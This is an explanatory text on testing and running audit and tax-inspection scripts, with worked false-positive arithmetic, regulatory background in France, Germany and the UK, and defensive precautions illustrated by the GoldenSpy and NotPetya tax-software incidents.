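Complete and unaltered data can still give a wrong result if the script is faulty. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a company has paid any supplier twice. A script that flags every repeated amount will wrongly list the monthly rent, while one that compares only invoice numbers will miss a duplicate if a clerk typed the number differently the second time. Inspectors therefore test a script before relying on it, and check what it flags before accusing anyone. The company may want to see how the inspector arrived at the result.

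### From a question to a script

Auditors have reason to look for duplicate payments because the supplier owes the money back, and tax officials because a company that records the same purchase twice declares too little profit. HKICPA recommends that the auditor first set the objective, then find out which files the company has and how they relate. After that, the auditor defines the test and the layout of the results, and arranges for a copy of the data.

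Finding out what the files contain can be the hardest part. According to CMS, French tax officials usually examine a company's system, or at least send the company a questionnaire, before they write their request. Companies often have only the user guide for their software, not the data dictionary, which explains what each field means, so officials may have to use their legal powers to get information from the software's publisher. The documentation must also match the version the company used in the years under inspection. A small company may have nobody who can help the auditor with the technical work, and HKICPA accepts that this can make computer-assisted techniques impracticable.

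A first version of the script for duplicate payments could look like this:

```
SELECT supplier_code, invoice_number, amount,
       COUNT(*) AS times_paid
FROM   payments
GROUP  BY supplier_code, invoice_number, amount
HAVING COUNT(*) > 1
```

The script groups payments that have the same supplier, invoice number and amount, then lists every group with more than one payment.

### A trial with five payments

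One check in the Hong Kong practice note is to run audit software on a small test file before the main one. The auditor can make up a file of five payments and decide in advance which ones the script should find. Payments 1 to 3 are for the same invoice, and payments 4 and 5 are rent.

| Payment | Supplier | Invoice number | Amount | Date (2025) | Duplicate? | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
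| 1 | 310 | 2051 | 860 | 3 March | No | Original | Not flagged |
| 2 | 310 | 2051 | 860 | 17 March | Yes | Found | Found |
| 3 | 310 | INV-2051 | 860 | 20 March | Yes | Missed | Found |
| 4 | 522 | 88 | 500 | 1 February | No | Not flagged | Not flagged |
| 5 | 522 | 91 | 500 | 1 March | No | Not flagged | Wrongly flagged |

The first version misses payment 3 because the clerk added "INV-" to the invoice number. The auditor writes a second version, which ignores invoice numbers and flags a payment if the company paid the same supplier the same amount in the previous 30 days. The second version finds payment 3 but also flags the March rent, because February has only 28 days.

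The auditor might still prefer the second version, since looking up a rent payment takes a few minutes and a missed duplicate could cost much more. But the trial covers only mistakes the auditor thought of. If the company has entered the same supplier twice in its master file, under codes 310 and 947, and paid the same invoice under both, both versions will miss the duplicate payment.

HKICPA also suggests comparing the code with the detailed specification. In this example, a reviewer should notice if the specification calls for 30 days and the script uses 3. Under the *Guidance Note on Computer Assisted Audit Techniques (CAATs)* (2003), issued for auditors in India, the extent of testing depends on how widely available and how stable the program is. A package that thousands of auditors have used for years probably calculates correctly, so the auditor can concentrate on the settings, such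 as the 30 days, which are new in every audit.

### Running the script on the real file

Before running a script, the auditor has to confirm that the file is complete and that it is the right one. A script run by mistake on last year's payments would still produce a plausible list of exceptions, because that file has the same layout as this year's. The auditor also has to check afterwards that the software worked as planned. If a complete payments file has 200,000 records and the script's log shows that it read only 180,000, the results are incomplete.

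When the script runs on the company's computers, the auditor depends on the company's controls over who can change programs and open files. If those controls are weak, HKICPA suggests using another computer. The auditor need not be in the room during the run, but being there makes it easier to correct mistakes quickly and control who receives the results. The auditor should discuss any tests on a system that is processing live business with the company's staff and get their approval first, to avoid accidentally damaging the records.

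The auditor then records the test in working papers, which should cover its purpose, the trial runs, the input, the processing, the output and the auditor's conclusions. The *Guidance Note on Computer Assisted Audit Techniques (CAATs)* also lists the script's settings or source code, and its log files. With these papers and the same data, a colleague could repeat the run and should get the same exceptions.

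### Why most exceptions can be false

Suppose that 40 of the 200,000 payments really are duplicates. The script finds 90% of them, and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other payments. Both figures sound good, but they produce this result:

- Real duplicates found: 90% of 40 = 36
- Payments wrongly flagged: 0.5% of 199,960 = about 1,000
- Share of exceptions that are real: 36 ÷ 1,036 = about 3.5%

More than 96 of every 100 exceptions are false because honest payments outnumber duplicates by about 5,000 to one, so wrongly flagging even a small percentage of them produces far more false exceptions than real ones. If each flagged payment were for £2,000, the list would total about £2.1 million, but the real duplicates would total £72,000. A tax official who disallowed the whole list would overstate the value of the duplicates by a factor of almost 29.

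The inspector therefore has to follow up each exception, for example by comparing the two invoices, checking the bank statement for both payments, and looking for a later refund. At ten minutes each, 1,036 exceptions would take about 173 hours, or more than four working weeks. The need for follow-up also weakens the case for using scripts to protect secrets. The payroll query in the first section narrowed 4,000 wages down to 30, but here the inspector may have to read around 2,000 invoices to find 36 duplicates.

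The inspector can shorten the list by removing regular payments such as rent, or by making the test stricter. The table compares the original script with a stricter one that finds 75% of duplicates and wrongly flags 0.05% of other payments. The last row shows the original script at a careless company with 4,000 duplicates.

| Case | Duplicates found | Duplicates missed | False exceptions | Share of exceptions that are real |
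|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original script, 40 duplicates | 36 | 4 | 1,000 | 3.5% |
| Stricter script, 40 duplicates | 30 | 10 | 100 | 23% |
| Original script, 4,000 duplicates | 3,600 | 400 | 980 | 79% |

The stricter script removes nine-tenths of the false exceptions but misses six more duplicates. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what a missed duplicate costs. The last row shows that a script that works very well at one company can produce mostly false exceptions at another because the second company makes fewer mistakes. An inspector who has used a script only on suspicious companies should expect it to do worse on ordinary ones.

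In a real inspection, nobody knows beforehand that the script finds 90% of duplicates. The inspector could estimate this by adding 50 invented duplicates to a copy of the file and counting how many of them the script finds, though the estimate would apply only to the kinds of duplicates the inspector invented. Checking a random sample of the unflagged payments would be much less useful, because only four of them are duplicates and a sample of 1,000 would have about a 2% chance of including one.

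### Matching files and repeating calculations

Searches for duplicates and gaps in numbering need only one file. With two files, an auditor can also look for records that appear in only one of them. ACCA gives the example of comparing the list of employees at the start of the year with the list at the end. Names that appear on only one list belong to employees who joined or left during the year. The auditor then looks for the personnel department's forms for each of them, because a new employee without a starter's form may not exist. The auditor must ask the company in good time to keep a copy of the list from the start of the year.

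Matching goes wrong when the two files identify the same thing differently. If payroll uses employee numbers and the personnel department uses names, an employee who changed her surname could appear as one person who left and another who joined.

In a recalculation, the script repeats a calculation for every record and lists the records where its answer differs from the company's. It might subtract deductions from gross wages and compare the result with net pay, or recalculate the interest on every loan. This is quick and gives few false exceptions if the auditor knows the rule. But if the company entered the wrong wage, the arithmetic will still be correct and the script won't list the record.

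### Feeding invented transactions to the company's system

File queries examine records that the company's system has already produced. To test the system itself, auditors give it invented transactions, known as test data, and compare what it does with what it should do.

Suppose the payroll system is meant to reject any weekly wage above $2,000. The auditor prepares one record for $900, one for exactly $2,000, one for $2,500 and one for an employee number that does not exist. The system should accept the first two and reject the others. If it accepts the $2,500 wage, the limit is not working, and the auditor will need to check the real wages more closely. If it rejects the wage of exactly $2,000, the programmer probably set the limit slightly too low. ACCA suggests testing with other deliberate errors, such as sales invoices that do not add up.

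The auditor can run test data "live", during normal processing, or "dead", in a separate run with copies of the company's files. A live test could corrupt the real files. A dead test avoids this, but the auditor can be less sure that the company uses the same program in its normal work. HKICPA recommends confirming that the program is the current version and that the company used it throughout the period under audit. If the company replaced its payroll program in November, for instance, an auditor who tested the new one in December would not learn how the old one handled wages in January.

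Test data can show that a program handles the auditor's cases correctly, but a dishonest programmer can write instructions for a case the auditor would never try. For example, a payroll program might calculate every wage correctly except one employee's, to which it adds $50 a week. The *Guidance Note on Computer Assisted Audit Techniques (CAATs)* therefore rates test data as adequate for finding major errors but less likely to detect deep-seated fraud.

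The guidance note lists other techniques that could help. "Mapping" software lists the instructions that a program did not use during a run, which may include the one behind the extra $50. Comparison software checks the company's program against a secure master copy. If the auditor compares source code, someone still has to confirm that the executable program came from it. The auditor can compare executable programs instead, but these can differ merely because someone compiled the same code again. All these techniques require a lot of skill. Reading the source code line by line also requires access, which a supplier may resist, as the American rules on tax software show.

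### A dummy customer in the live system

An integrated test facility lets auditors test the program a company uses every day while keeping test transactions out of real customers' records. The auditor and the company set up a dummy unit, such as a fictitious customer, employee or department. The auditor then enters invented transactions for it, and the system processes them alongside the day's real ones.

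If a dummy customer with a credit limit of £20,000 orders goods for £30,000, the system should stop the order. The auditor works out the expected result of each transaction, compares it with the actual result, and makes sure the company removes the test entries afterwards. An invented sale that stays in the ledger will overstate the company's income, and a warehouse that doesn't know about the test might try to send the goods.

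The auditor can be confident that the test used the real program. However, some of the company's staff have to know about the dummy customer, and a dishonest employee could make sure its orders always go through correctly. The method also briefly adds false entries to genuine records. A related method, in which the auditor's own code stays inside the company's system, poses larger risks for the company.

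### Reprocessing real data in the auditor's own program

In a parallel simulation, the auditor writes a program that does the same job as part of the company's system. The auditor then runs the company's real transactions through the program, rather than invented test transactions, and lists where its results differ from the system's.

Suppose a wholesaler uses a program to charge customers interest on late payments. The auditor writes a second program that calculates the interest from the customers' contracts, and runs it on the year's 60,000 invoices. The two programs' results match except for 160 invoices, all due on 29 February 2024. One of the programs probably handles leap years incorrectly, and the auditor has to find out which before reporting an error.

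The auditor should base the program on the contracts rather than the company's code. Otherwise, it may repeat the company's mistakes, a risk GAO took when it reused the housing agency's accounting routines. A second interest calculation is easy enough to write, but a program that imitates a whole billing system could take months. The *Guidance Note on Computer Assisted Audit Techniques (CAATs)* also mentions high initial costs and the need to adapt audit software to different machines. Auditors can spread the cost over several years if the company's system stays the same.

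A simpler check is to repeat the company's own processing. CMS describes how a company can rerun its standard queries for tax officials on the basic data in a test environment, to see whether the results match the reports it showed them earlier. This would reveal edits made to a report after the system produced it, but not a faulty query, which would produce the same error both times.

### The rules since 2004

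The Hong Kong practice note follows IAPS 1009, an international statement on computer-assisted techniques, in all material respects. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) withdrew that statement and three others on computer systems with effect from 31 December 2004. According to IAS Plus' *IAASB withdraws four IT-related IAPSs* (2005), the board considered them unnecessary because its revised auditing standards already assumed that companies process their records by computer.

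Trial runs and code reviews are as useful as before, but auditors no longer have a separate international statement on how to control a script. They have to apply general standards, mainly ISA 330 on responding to risks, ISA 500 on audit evidence and ISA 520 on analytical procedures, such as comparing this year's figures with last year's. Their firms must also follow quality management standards. The British one, ISQM (UK) 1, requires firms to set objectives for how they obtain, develop, maintain and use technology.

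The changes that IAASB (2026) proposed in August cover all three of these standards. The board is accepting comments until 15 December (IAASB, *Strengthening the Risk-Based Audit Framework*) and plans to finish the standards in the last quarter of 2027 (IAASB, *Summary Work Plan 2024-2027*, 2026).

"Automated tools and techniques" has become a common name for audit software, but the IAASB's *Technology Catalog of Issues* (2026) reports that people are unsure what the term covers. Some have asked whether it includes a routine calculation in Microsoft Excel. If a future standard requires auditors to test all such tools, whether they must also test thousands of ordinary spreadsheets will depend on the definition.

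### How six British firms certify their tools

Large audit firms now test many of their tools centrally, so that each audit team does not have to do all the testing itself. The *Thematic Review* (2025) by the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, examined how the six largest firms (BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC) do this. It is based mainly on documents and interviews from 2024, and on a small sample of tools.

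All six firms tested whether a tool worked as intended before releasing it, for example by comparing its output with what they expected or by reviewing its logic or code. Many firms then tried the tool on a few audits, and some chose lower-risk companies. Audit teams remained responsible for checking that the data they put into the tool were complete and accurate, but some firms' certification forms did not say so explicitly.

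Only two firms recorded a tool's limitations on the certification form. The others put them in training or guidance material where relevant. Leaving them off the form seems a weak point, because an auditor who sees "certified" there may not look for a separate warning. The duplicate-payment script, for example, is reliable only for someone who knows that it misses suppliers with two codes.

The audit team itself certifies scripts made for a single audit, which are mostly data queries in SQL, Python or similar tools. It does this by filling in a form and keeping it on the audit file. The form typically covers the source of the data, the settings, how the team checked the code, and what it did about the exceptions. Some firms were still developing this process, and the FRC found forms whose wording suggested that filling them in was optional. Some firms also let tools skip central certification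 if only a few teams used them. The main check on the scripts most like those in this section therefore tends to come from the people who wrote them and want to use them.

Firms usually recertified a tool only when it changed, and mostly relied on the person in charge of it to notice the change. One firm required recertification at least every three years. A fixed limit makes sense because a script can become wrong without anyone editing it, for instance when a company's new accounting system records refunds as positive amounts. Some older tools had never been formally certified, although the firms said they had tested these tools when they were new.

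The FRC reported that audit teams were using more tools, of more kinds, but none of the six firms formally measured how the tools affected audit quality. The increase in use is not evidence that audits have improved. Where firms monitored use, they mostly counted how many teams had a tool, typically to manage software licences. They could have learned more by recording how many exceptions each script produced and how many turned out to be real.

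Tools that use artificial intelligence are harder to certify in this way because an auditor may be unable to explain why the software flagged a payment. The firms told the FRC that their existing procedures might not cover the additional risks and that they planned to change those procedures. The FRC's *AI in audit* (2025) requires auditors to document such tools on the audit file but lets firms keep some development details centrally. The FRC has since issued guidance on generative and agentic AI. ACCA's *FRC guidance on AI tools in audit engagements* notes that auditors are still as accountable for the quality of their work as before.

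### Letting the company check the result

Certification gives the inspector's side confidence in a script. A company facing a higher tax bill will want to check the result for itself, so it needs to know what the inspector did.

According to BOFiP, the French instruction of 2012, since replaced, required officials who analysed copies of a company's files to tell the company which programs they had used, how they had run them and what documentation they had created. They did this in the discussion that French law requires between an inspector and the company. They also had to give the company the results behind any correction and a clear account of their approach, so that it could respond. The company could choose to receive the results on paper or electronically.

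With this information, a company could find the kind of mistake that the trial with five payments revealed. Suppose an official rejects 36 purchases as duplicates because the script matched them by supplier and amount within 30 days. The company might show that six were separate deliveries of the same product at the same price. If it received only the total, it would have to guess which purchases the official meant.

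The company could also ask for a second run. Officials had to return its files and keep no copies, so a company that disputed the processing afterwards had to supply copies identical to the first ones. The officials could then repeat the original processing and add steps to take account of the company's objections. In the example, they might match delivery notes as well as payments.

Repeating the same script on the same files shows whether someone changed the result or made a mistake in the first run, but not whether the script's logic is sound, so a company needs to see the program as well. The rule also required the company to keep the files, and a company that could no longer produce them lost this way of contesting the result. Because the officials had no copy of their own, they could not easily tell whether the second set of files was identical to the first. Both sides could have settled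 this in minutes if they had signed a record of the files' hash at the first handover, as they do when French officials make a surprise visit.

### Statistical tests in tax disputes

A company can answer a duplicate-payment exception by producing a separate invoice for each payment. A statistical test is harder to answer because it may suggest that something is wrong with the accounts without identifying any particular record.

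German tax officials, for example, compare a restaurant's or bar's purchases with its sales over successive short periods. If a bar spends €1,000 on drinks in each of two weeks but reports sales of €3,000 in the first and €2,000 in the second, an official may suspect that the owner left €1,000 of the second week's sales out of the books. But the owner may instead have stocked up for a busy weekend.

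In 2015, Germany's Federal Fiscal Court limited the use of this method (case X R 20/13). The method requires a largely constant relationship between the goods a business uses and its sales. If the books are formally in order, or have only minor formal defects, officials generally cannot use this comparison alone to prove the books wrong. They can use it to decide where to look, but then need other evidence, such as a supplier's invoice for drinks that the bar never recorded.

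The French instruction took a similar approach. Officials could estimate a company's sales by statistical or other methods after finding its computerised accounts irregular or unconvincing, and BOFiP told them to consider how extensive and serious the defects were before rejecting the accounts. These limits reduce the harm from false exceptions, because an unusual pattern does not by itself raise an honest business's tax bill, but they also protect a dishonest business whose books look tidy.

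### A German restaurant asks for the formulas

A company that runs a restaurant in Germany tried to use data protection law to find out how tax officials had analysed its records. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to see the data others hold about them, and German tax law extends its rules to companies. During an inspection, the company asked to see its file. The tax office refused but handed over various documents, and later a USB stick with spreadsheets from the inspection. The company also wanted the data the office had generated from its records, and the tables, formulas, queries and work instructions used to produce it. Bundesfinanzhof's *Inhalt und Grenzen des Auskunftsanspruchs nach Art. 15 DSGVO* (2025) is the Federal Fiscal Court's decision of 9 September on this request.

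The court held that the company had no right under the regulation to the formulas, the general processing steps or the work instructions. A formula in a spreadsheet is not information about the company just because the company's figures are in the same table.

The regulation requires an explanation of the logic involved when a computer alone makes a decision with legal or similarly serious effects. The court found that this requirement did not apply because the analysis only informed an official's decision. An official still had to examine the result before demanding documents, writing a report or changing a tax bill. The same was true of the risk software that picks out cases for officials to check.

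The court's test is whether an official has the authority to correct the computer's result, however rarely officials use it. An official who accepted all 1,036 exceptions without looking at an invoice would be a poor safeguard, but the company still could not use this rule to demand the script as long as the official was free to reject them.

The company had more success requesting the results. The court held that conclusions about a taxpayer count as data about that taxpayer, whether officials collected them or generated them with a computer, and whether they are in a query, an email or an internal note. The tax office could not refuse on the grounds that the company already had some of the information or that answering would take too much work. In the duplicate-payment example, the company could therefore in principle ask for the list of flagged payments but not for the script that produced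 it. It would then know which findings to rebut, but would have to work out for itself why each payment was flagged.

Even the right to the results has exceptions in German tax law. The Bundesfinanzhof sent the case back to the tax court in Münster to decide whether any of them applied and whether the company is entitled to copies. The tax office has to show that an exception applies. It first refused the request in May 2019, and more than six years later the company still did not know which of its data it would receive.

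## Protecting the company from the inspector's software

The German restaurant wanted the tax office's formulas so that it could contest the result, but a company also has reason to ask what an inspector's software will do to its computers. Suppose an official wants to match a wholesaler's 60,000 orders with its 60,000 invoices, but leaves out the line of the script that links each invoice to its order. The database will pair every order with every invoice, producing 3.6 billion rows, and the sales staff may be unable to enter new orders until someone stops the query. A script with a wrong command could also overwrite the delivery dates, and a program with an internet connection could send the customer list to a stranger.

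The wholesaler can read the code before it runs, or set up the computer so that the code can do little harm whatever it contains. Reading is practical for a ten-line query but much less so for a large, ready-made program that changes every few weeks, as companies in China and Ukraine discovered.

### Setting up a computer for the official

French rules largely leave companies to protect their own systems from the inspector's software. The 2012 BOFiP instruction called for a balance between the inspection and the company's daily business, but did not list the protective measures a company should take. CMS gives companies practical advice on such measures.

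The separate PC that the company provides keeps the official away from employees' computers, files and passwords. Some business applications do not run on a PC, and the company must connect the PC to them over its network. This connection weakens the separation, so the company should limit it to the applications the official needs.

CMS also describes giving officials copies of the company's programs and data. Running the faulty query on a copy slows down only the computer that holds it. If a script overwrites the delivery dates, the company can make another copy. The official has to check the copy against control totals, as with any extract.

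Some software runs only on a supplier's servers, so the company may be unable to provide a copy. CMS recommends giving the official a user account that can only read and extract the necessary data. The system then rejects any command to change or delete a record, whether the official typed it by mistake or someone hid it in a script. Hruschka's *Digitale Aspekte von Betriebsprüfungen, GoBD & Co*, a 2025 presentation from the Munich tax office, calls the read-only account for German officials an "auditor role". Officials may not download the data themselves.

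The ban on downloading makes the German role safer for the company than an account that permits extraction. But someone has to set up either account correctly. If the role includes the payroll by mistake, the official can read everyone's wages. A read-only account also would not stop the query with 3.6 billion rows, because that query only reads data.

CMS advises companies to avoid PCs with disc drives and USB ports, or to lock the drives and ports. This makes it harder to carry files away, keeps out malware from infected USB sticks, and stops officials from installing their own tools. An official with a prepared script has to type it in or ask the company's staff to load it, which gives the staff a chance to read it first.

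The company may also have one of its computer specialists stay with the official. CMS suggests this mainly as a courtesy, but the specialist can also stop a runaway query and explain what a field means before the official misreads it. Watching the screen is less useful against a hidden function, because a program can do a great deal without displaying anything.

Finally, CMS recommends saving the folder with the official's work after each visit. It holds the source files, intermediate files and results, so the company can later reconstruct much of what the official did. This does not prevent damage, but it helps the company investigate it. The company should keep the copy on another machine, where the official's software cannot alter it.

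CMS reports no case in which an official's script damaged a company's system, and nobody seems to have measured how much each precaution helps. But most of the precautions are cheap, and a company that already has a system for testing new software could adapt it for an inspection.

### Programs that the authority writes and the company runs

Some tax authorities issue a program for companies to run themselves. Romania's tax authority, ANAF, provides a free program called DUKIntegrator, which companies use to check their tax declarations, including the SAF-T file. The company exports the file from its accounting software, runs the check, then corrects any errors and repeats the check until the file passes. The program then produces an official PDF, which the company signs digitally.

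According to *About the DUK validator integration*, a help page from the software vendor Thomson Reuters, the company sends the checked SAF-T file and the signed PDF to ANAF's website. *Tax declarations (authoring, validation, signing, status)*, an independent developer's documentation for anafpy, describes how a company checks and signs tax declarations on its own computer. Filing is a separate step, which the developer tested in July 2026. The company can therefore correct a declaration that fails the check before it sends anything to ANAF.

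ANAF also has a program that checks every SAF-T file in a folder. For each one, it saves a file of general information in the same folder, and a second file if it finds errors. The company can open and read these result files.

Updates come from ANAF's server. The anafpy documentation shows a list of the current versions of the main program and of the modules for each tax form, with download addresses and a change history. A company can compare this list with what it has installed. The history is the authority's own description of the changes, which the company cannot confirm without examining the code. A specialist can usually turn the modules, which are compiled Java packages, back into fairly readable code, but would have to repeat the work after every update.

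Brazil's tax authority, the Receita Federal, issues a similar program, the PVA (*Programa Validador e Assinador*, or "validating and signing program"), for the digital books that companies must file. The company imports its file, corrects the errors that the program lists, signs the file and sends it to the authority. The PVA also comes as a finished program without its source code, and companies download new versions from the authority.

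The arrangement suits the authority because every company runs the same checks. It also protects companies from an inspector's improvised script and lets them see the errors before the authority does. But a company that distrusts the program has little choice about installing it, because it still has to file its taxes. An attacker who got into such a program could reach thousands of companies at once.

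### Hidden functions in Chinese tax software

In April 2020, the security firm Trustwave examined the network of a technology company that had recently opened offices in China and found a program sending information about the computer to a suspicious internet address. The company's local bank had required it to install Intelligent Tax, a program made by the Golden Tax Department of Aisino Corporation for paying local taxes. Trustwave's *The Golden Tax Department and the Emergence of GoldenSpy Malware* reports that the tax software worked as advertised but also installed a backdoor, a hidden way for an outsider to control the computer. Trustwave named the backdoor GoldenSpy.

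The backdoor arrived without notice two hours after the tax software and stayed on the computer even if the company uninstalled the tax software. It also carried a digital signature from another company, Chenkuo Network Technology, but even a valid signature cannot show that a program is harmless.

Trustwave published its findings on 25 June. Three days later, the tax software began silently downloading a program that removed GoldenSpy, its log and finally itself, according to Trustwave's follow-up, *GoldenSpy*. This ended the immediate danger but also destroyed evidence on the computers of companies that had not yet looked for it. Whoever controlled the updates could evidently still install or delete software on those machines. A company that had kept its network records elsewhere would still have had those records to investigate.

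Trustwave did not know who was behind GoldenSpy, what they wanted or how many companies they had reached. Aisino and Chenkuo had not responded by the time Trustwave published. SC Magazine's *Tax software used by Chinese banking clients installs GoldenSpy backdoor* reported that it was unknown whether the bank, either company or another party such as the Chinese government was responsible.

The FBI alert *Chinese Government-Mandated Tax Software Contains Malware, Enabling Backdoor Access* (July 2020) goes further and warns American companies that the Chinese government might target them. It explains that companies had to use software from one of two authorised providers, Aisino or Baiwang, and that a state-owned body with links to Chinese military intelligence oversaw both. It also describes how a US pharmaceutical company discovered in April 2019 that malware in Baiwang's software had opened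 a backdoor on its network.

The two cases involve both authorised providers, so an isolated accident is less likely. State oversight is another reason for suspicion, but the alert presents no direct evidence that the government ordered the backdoors. It is well established that tax software delivered them, but not who put them in the software.

### Compromised updates in Ukraine

M.E.Doc was a popular accounting program that Ukrainian companies used to send tax information to the government. On 27 June 2017, attackers used it to launch the NotPetya malware, which spread to computers in Ukraine and abroad. Its makers demanded $300 in bitcoin to unlock a computer's files, but they had made recovery very unlikely because they wanted to cause damage.

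*Analysis of TeleBots cunning backdoor* (2017), by the security firm ESET, examines every M.E.Doc update from that year and reports a backdoor in at least three of them, released on 14 April, 15 May and 22 June. The backdoor collected passwords and the official registration numbers of the companies whose accounts were on the computer, so the attackers could tell whose network they had entered.

The backdoor sent this information to M.E.Doc's official server, along with the program's ordinary requests for updates. GoldenSpy instead contacted a server unrelated to the tax software. A company that let its tax software connect only to the publisher's own server would have cut GoldenSpy off from its operators, but would have noticed nothing unusual about M.E.Doc.

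Reading the code would not have been a reliable defence either. ESET counted 11 clean updates between the first and last of the three bad ones. A company that had carefully examined a clean update would have found no backdoor and might have installed the next one without checking it. The full program took up about 1.5 gigabytes, and even after the attack ESET could not rule out further backdoors. ESET thought the attackers probably had access to the source code, which few customers see.

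More is known here about who was responsible than in the Chinese cases. ESET treats M.E.Doc as legitimate software that attackers had compromised, and blames a group it calls TeleBots. In October 2020, an American grand jury indicted six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over NotPetya and other attacks, though an indictment is not a finding of guilt. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* lists "Telebots" among researchers' names for the officers' group, and puts the losses of three of the victims at nearly $1 billion. According to the legal publication Lawfare, the hackers redirected computers looking for M.E.Doc updates to a server they controlled in France.

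M.E.Doc and Intelligent Tax handled tax filings and were not inspectors' analysis tools. Both needed a network connection and frequent updates, which made them harder to isolate than a script that an official runs once on a PC. The two cases are therefore more relevant as a warning about programs such as DUKIntegrator and the PVA than about such scripts, but they are not evidence that anyone has tampered with those programs.

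### Auditor code that stays in the company's system

An auditor's script normally finishes within hours, but an embedded audit module stays in the company's system and collects information all year. *Continuous Auditing of Database Applications* (2018), a reprint of a 1989 paper, defines these modules as sections of code built into application programs to continuously capture information relevant to an audit. It demonstrates the method on a database and adds an interface that lets the auditor view what the modules have collected.

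For example, a module might copy every payment above £10,000 that the same employee entered and approved. The auditor could learn of each payment the same day instead of months later, before anyone had time to alter the record.

The company accepts a larger risk in return, because the module runs inside the system that the business depends on. Adding a fifth of a second to each of 50,000 daily transactions would use nearly three extra hours of processing time a day. A fault in the module could stop payments. The company cannot move it to a separate PC or a copy of the system, because it has to monitor transactions as they happen. Someone also has to retest it whenever the company updates the surrounding software, and the next auditor may want a different module.

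These drawbacks probably explain part of the low adoption, but the research offers little direct evidence. *Continuous Auditing in ERP System Environments* (Kuhn and Sutton, 2010), which compared the strengths and weaknesses of the various designs, noted that recent research had focused heavily on whether the designs were practical and feasible. Such research can show that a module would run, but not why a company would refuse it.

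A survey in Compact's *Continuous auditing continuous monitoring* found that only 9% of respondents had embedded both continuous auditing and continuous monitoring (management's own version) across their organisations, though 83% had at least considered them. The 9% does not measure how many companies have embedded audit modules, because the survey also covers continuous methods that put no auditor code in the company's system.

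Companies can also get much of the benefit less intrusively. *Continuous Monitoring of Business Process Controls* (2018), a reprint of a 2006 paper, describes a pilot in the American internal IT audit department of Siemens. The researchers built a completely independent monitoring system that ran on top of the company's business system and could only read from it. Such a monitor cannot change a payment, but it may miss a record that someone alters between two readings. The Siemens auditors were employees, and a company might be less willing to give an outside firm a permanent connection, even a read-only one.

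### Protections that work on unread code

The table sorts the protections by whether someone has to understand the software for them to work.

| Protection | Does someone have to read the code? | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the script or source code | Yes | The reviewer misses something, or an update replaces the reviewed version |
| Publisher's digital signature | No, but the company has to trust the publisher | The publisher is dishonest, or an attacker has got into its systems |
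| Separate PC without a network connection | No | Data leave in the result file |
| Copy of the data | No | The copy leaks |
| Read-only account | No | A query slows the live system, or data leak |
| Locked USB ports and disc drives | No | Data leave over the network |
| Company technician in the room | No, but it helps | The software works unseen |
| Saved record on another machine | No | The company discovers the harm too late |

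Code review is most useful for short scripts. The wholesaler's database specialist could spot the missing line in the matching query within minutes, and a plain query like that one cannot install a backdoor. For a compiled program, the company would need the source code, a skilled reviewer and some assurance that the program on its computer was built from that code. The company can record the hash of the version it reviewed and refuse to run any other, but then it has to review each update or go without it. Hardware that proves which program ran could help an inspector trust the result, but it would not show the company whether the program was safe.

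The other protections are more dependable because they limit what any program can do, including one from a dishonest author. They work best together. On an offline PC with locked ports and a copy of the order files, even a malicious script could damage only the copy, and could get data out only through the result file. If that file has 45 rows, the company's staff can read all of it before the official takes it away. They could not read two million rows, so a program could hide other records in a file that long.

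These protections leave the company in control of the computer, so a dishonest company could alter the script or the copy before the official uses them. The official can reduce this risk by checking the script's hash on the day, comparing the copy with control totals and adding a few test records whose results only the official knows. None of these checks requires an internet connection or permission to write to the company's live records.

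## Controlling what inspectors take away and keep

When an inspector's script finishes, the computer usually holds three kinds of file. In the French query about December orders, the source files are the company's 60,000 orders and its invoices. The intermediate file is the official's list matching each order to its invoice, and the result file contains the 45 exceptions. The official needs the 45 exceptions to continue the inspection. A competitor would learn far more from the matched list, which shows what every customer bought and at what price.

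### Exporting only the result file

When officials work on a company's own equipment, the law firm CMS recommends that the company let them take away only the results, either printed or saved as a text, CSV or Excel file. The source and intermediate files stay in the official's folder on the company's PC. This is advice, not a legal rule, but officials have no right to copies when they work this way.

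If the matched list has 20 columns, it contains 1.2 million items of data. The result file has 45 rows and four columns, or 180 items, so an employee can read them all before the official leaves. But if the official dropped the two date conditions and added the customer's name, the same script would export the whole order book. The company can guard against this by agreeing on the columns and a maximum number of rows before the run.

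The official also gives up the ability to have the analysis repeated at the tax office if the company disputes it a year later. It can be repeated on the company's saved folder instead, provided that both sides signed a record of the folder's hash when the official left.

Some inspections don't allow this arrangement. Under article L47 AA, also in the code on Légifrance, French officials can examine a company's accounts from their own office. The company must send its FEC within 15 days of receiving the notice, and officials may also run analyses on any other files it sends. They have six months from receiving the FEC to propose a correction or close the case. The company always hands over a full copy of its ledger, so the ledger's secrecy depends on what the authority does with that copy.

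### From returning copies to destroying them

French officials used to give the copies back. The 2012 instruction from BOFiP required them to do so before the authority began collecting any extra tax, or after telling the company that it owed none, and barred them from keeping a duplicate. The official and the company signed a record of the handover, or the authority sent the files by registered post. If the files were on the authority's USB stick or hard drive, officials returned them on a CD-ROM.

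The signed record proved that the company had received a disc, but did not rule out that the authority had kept another copy. The authority copied the data onto a CD-ROM to hand back and kept the stick, so the company had to trust officials to erase the stick.

For inspections announced since January 2014, the authority destroys its copies of the accounting files instead. The 2017 BOFiP guidance, since replaced, applied this to all of an inspection's files, whatever years they covered. It still described the signed return for older inspections but provided no certificate of destruction for newer ones. Destruction is more practical when companies send files through a secure server, as that guidance allowed, but it leaves the company with even less evidence than the signed return did.

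The law now sets the same deadline for destroying the FEC, copies handed over for computer processing, and the authority's sealed copy from a surprise visit. Officials must destroy them before the *mise en recouvrement*, the formal step that starts collection of the extra tax. A company can still contest the tax after that, when officials no longer have its files. The loss to officials is limited, because the code generally bars them from inspecting the same tax for the same period twice, except in cases such as fraud.

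The article requires officials to destroy "copies of the files transmitted" but does not mention files they made from those copies. Officials presumably need to keep the 45 rows to defend the tax bill, but the matched list of 60,000 orders reproduces much of what the company handed over. A clearer rule would also name intermediate files.

### When the authority kept the files

Conseil d'Etat's *Société Cortansa* (2016) concerned a small company whose accounts tax officials inspected in late 2009. The officials rejected two provisions totalling €121,682 and charged extra tax for 2006. The company had given them PDF copies of its accounting files. The law at the time required the officials to return these copies before collecting the tax, but they did not.

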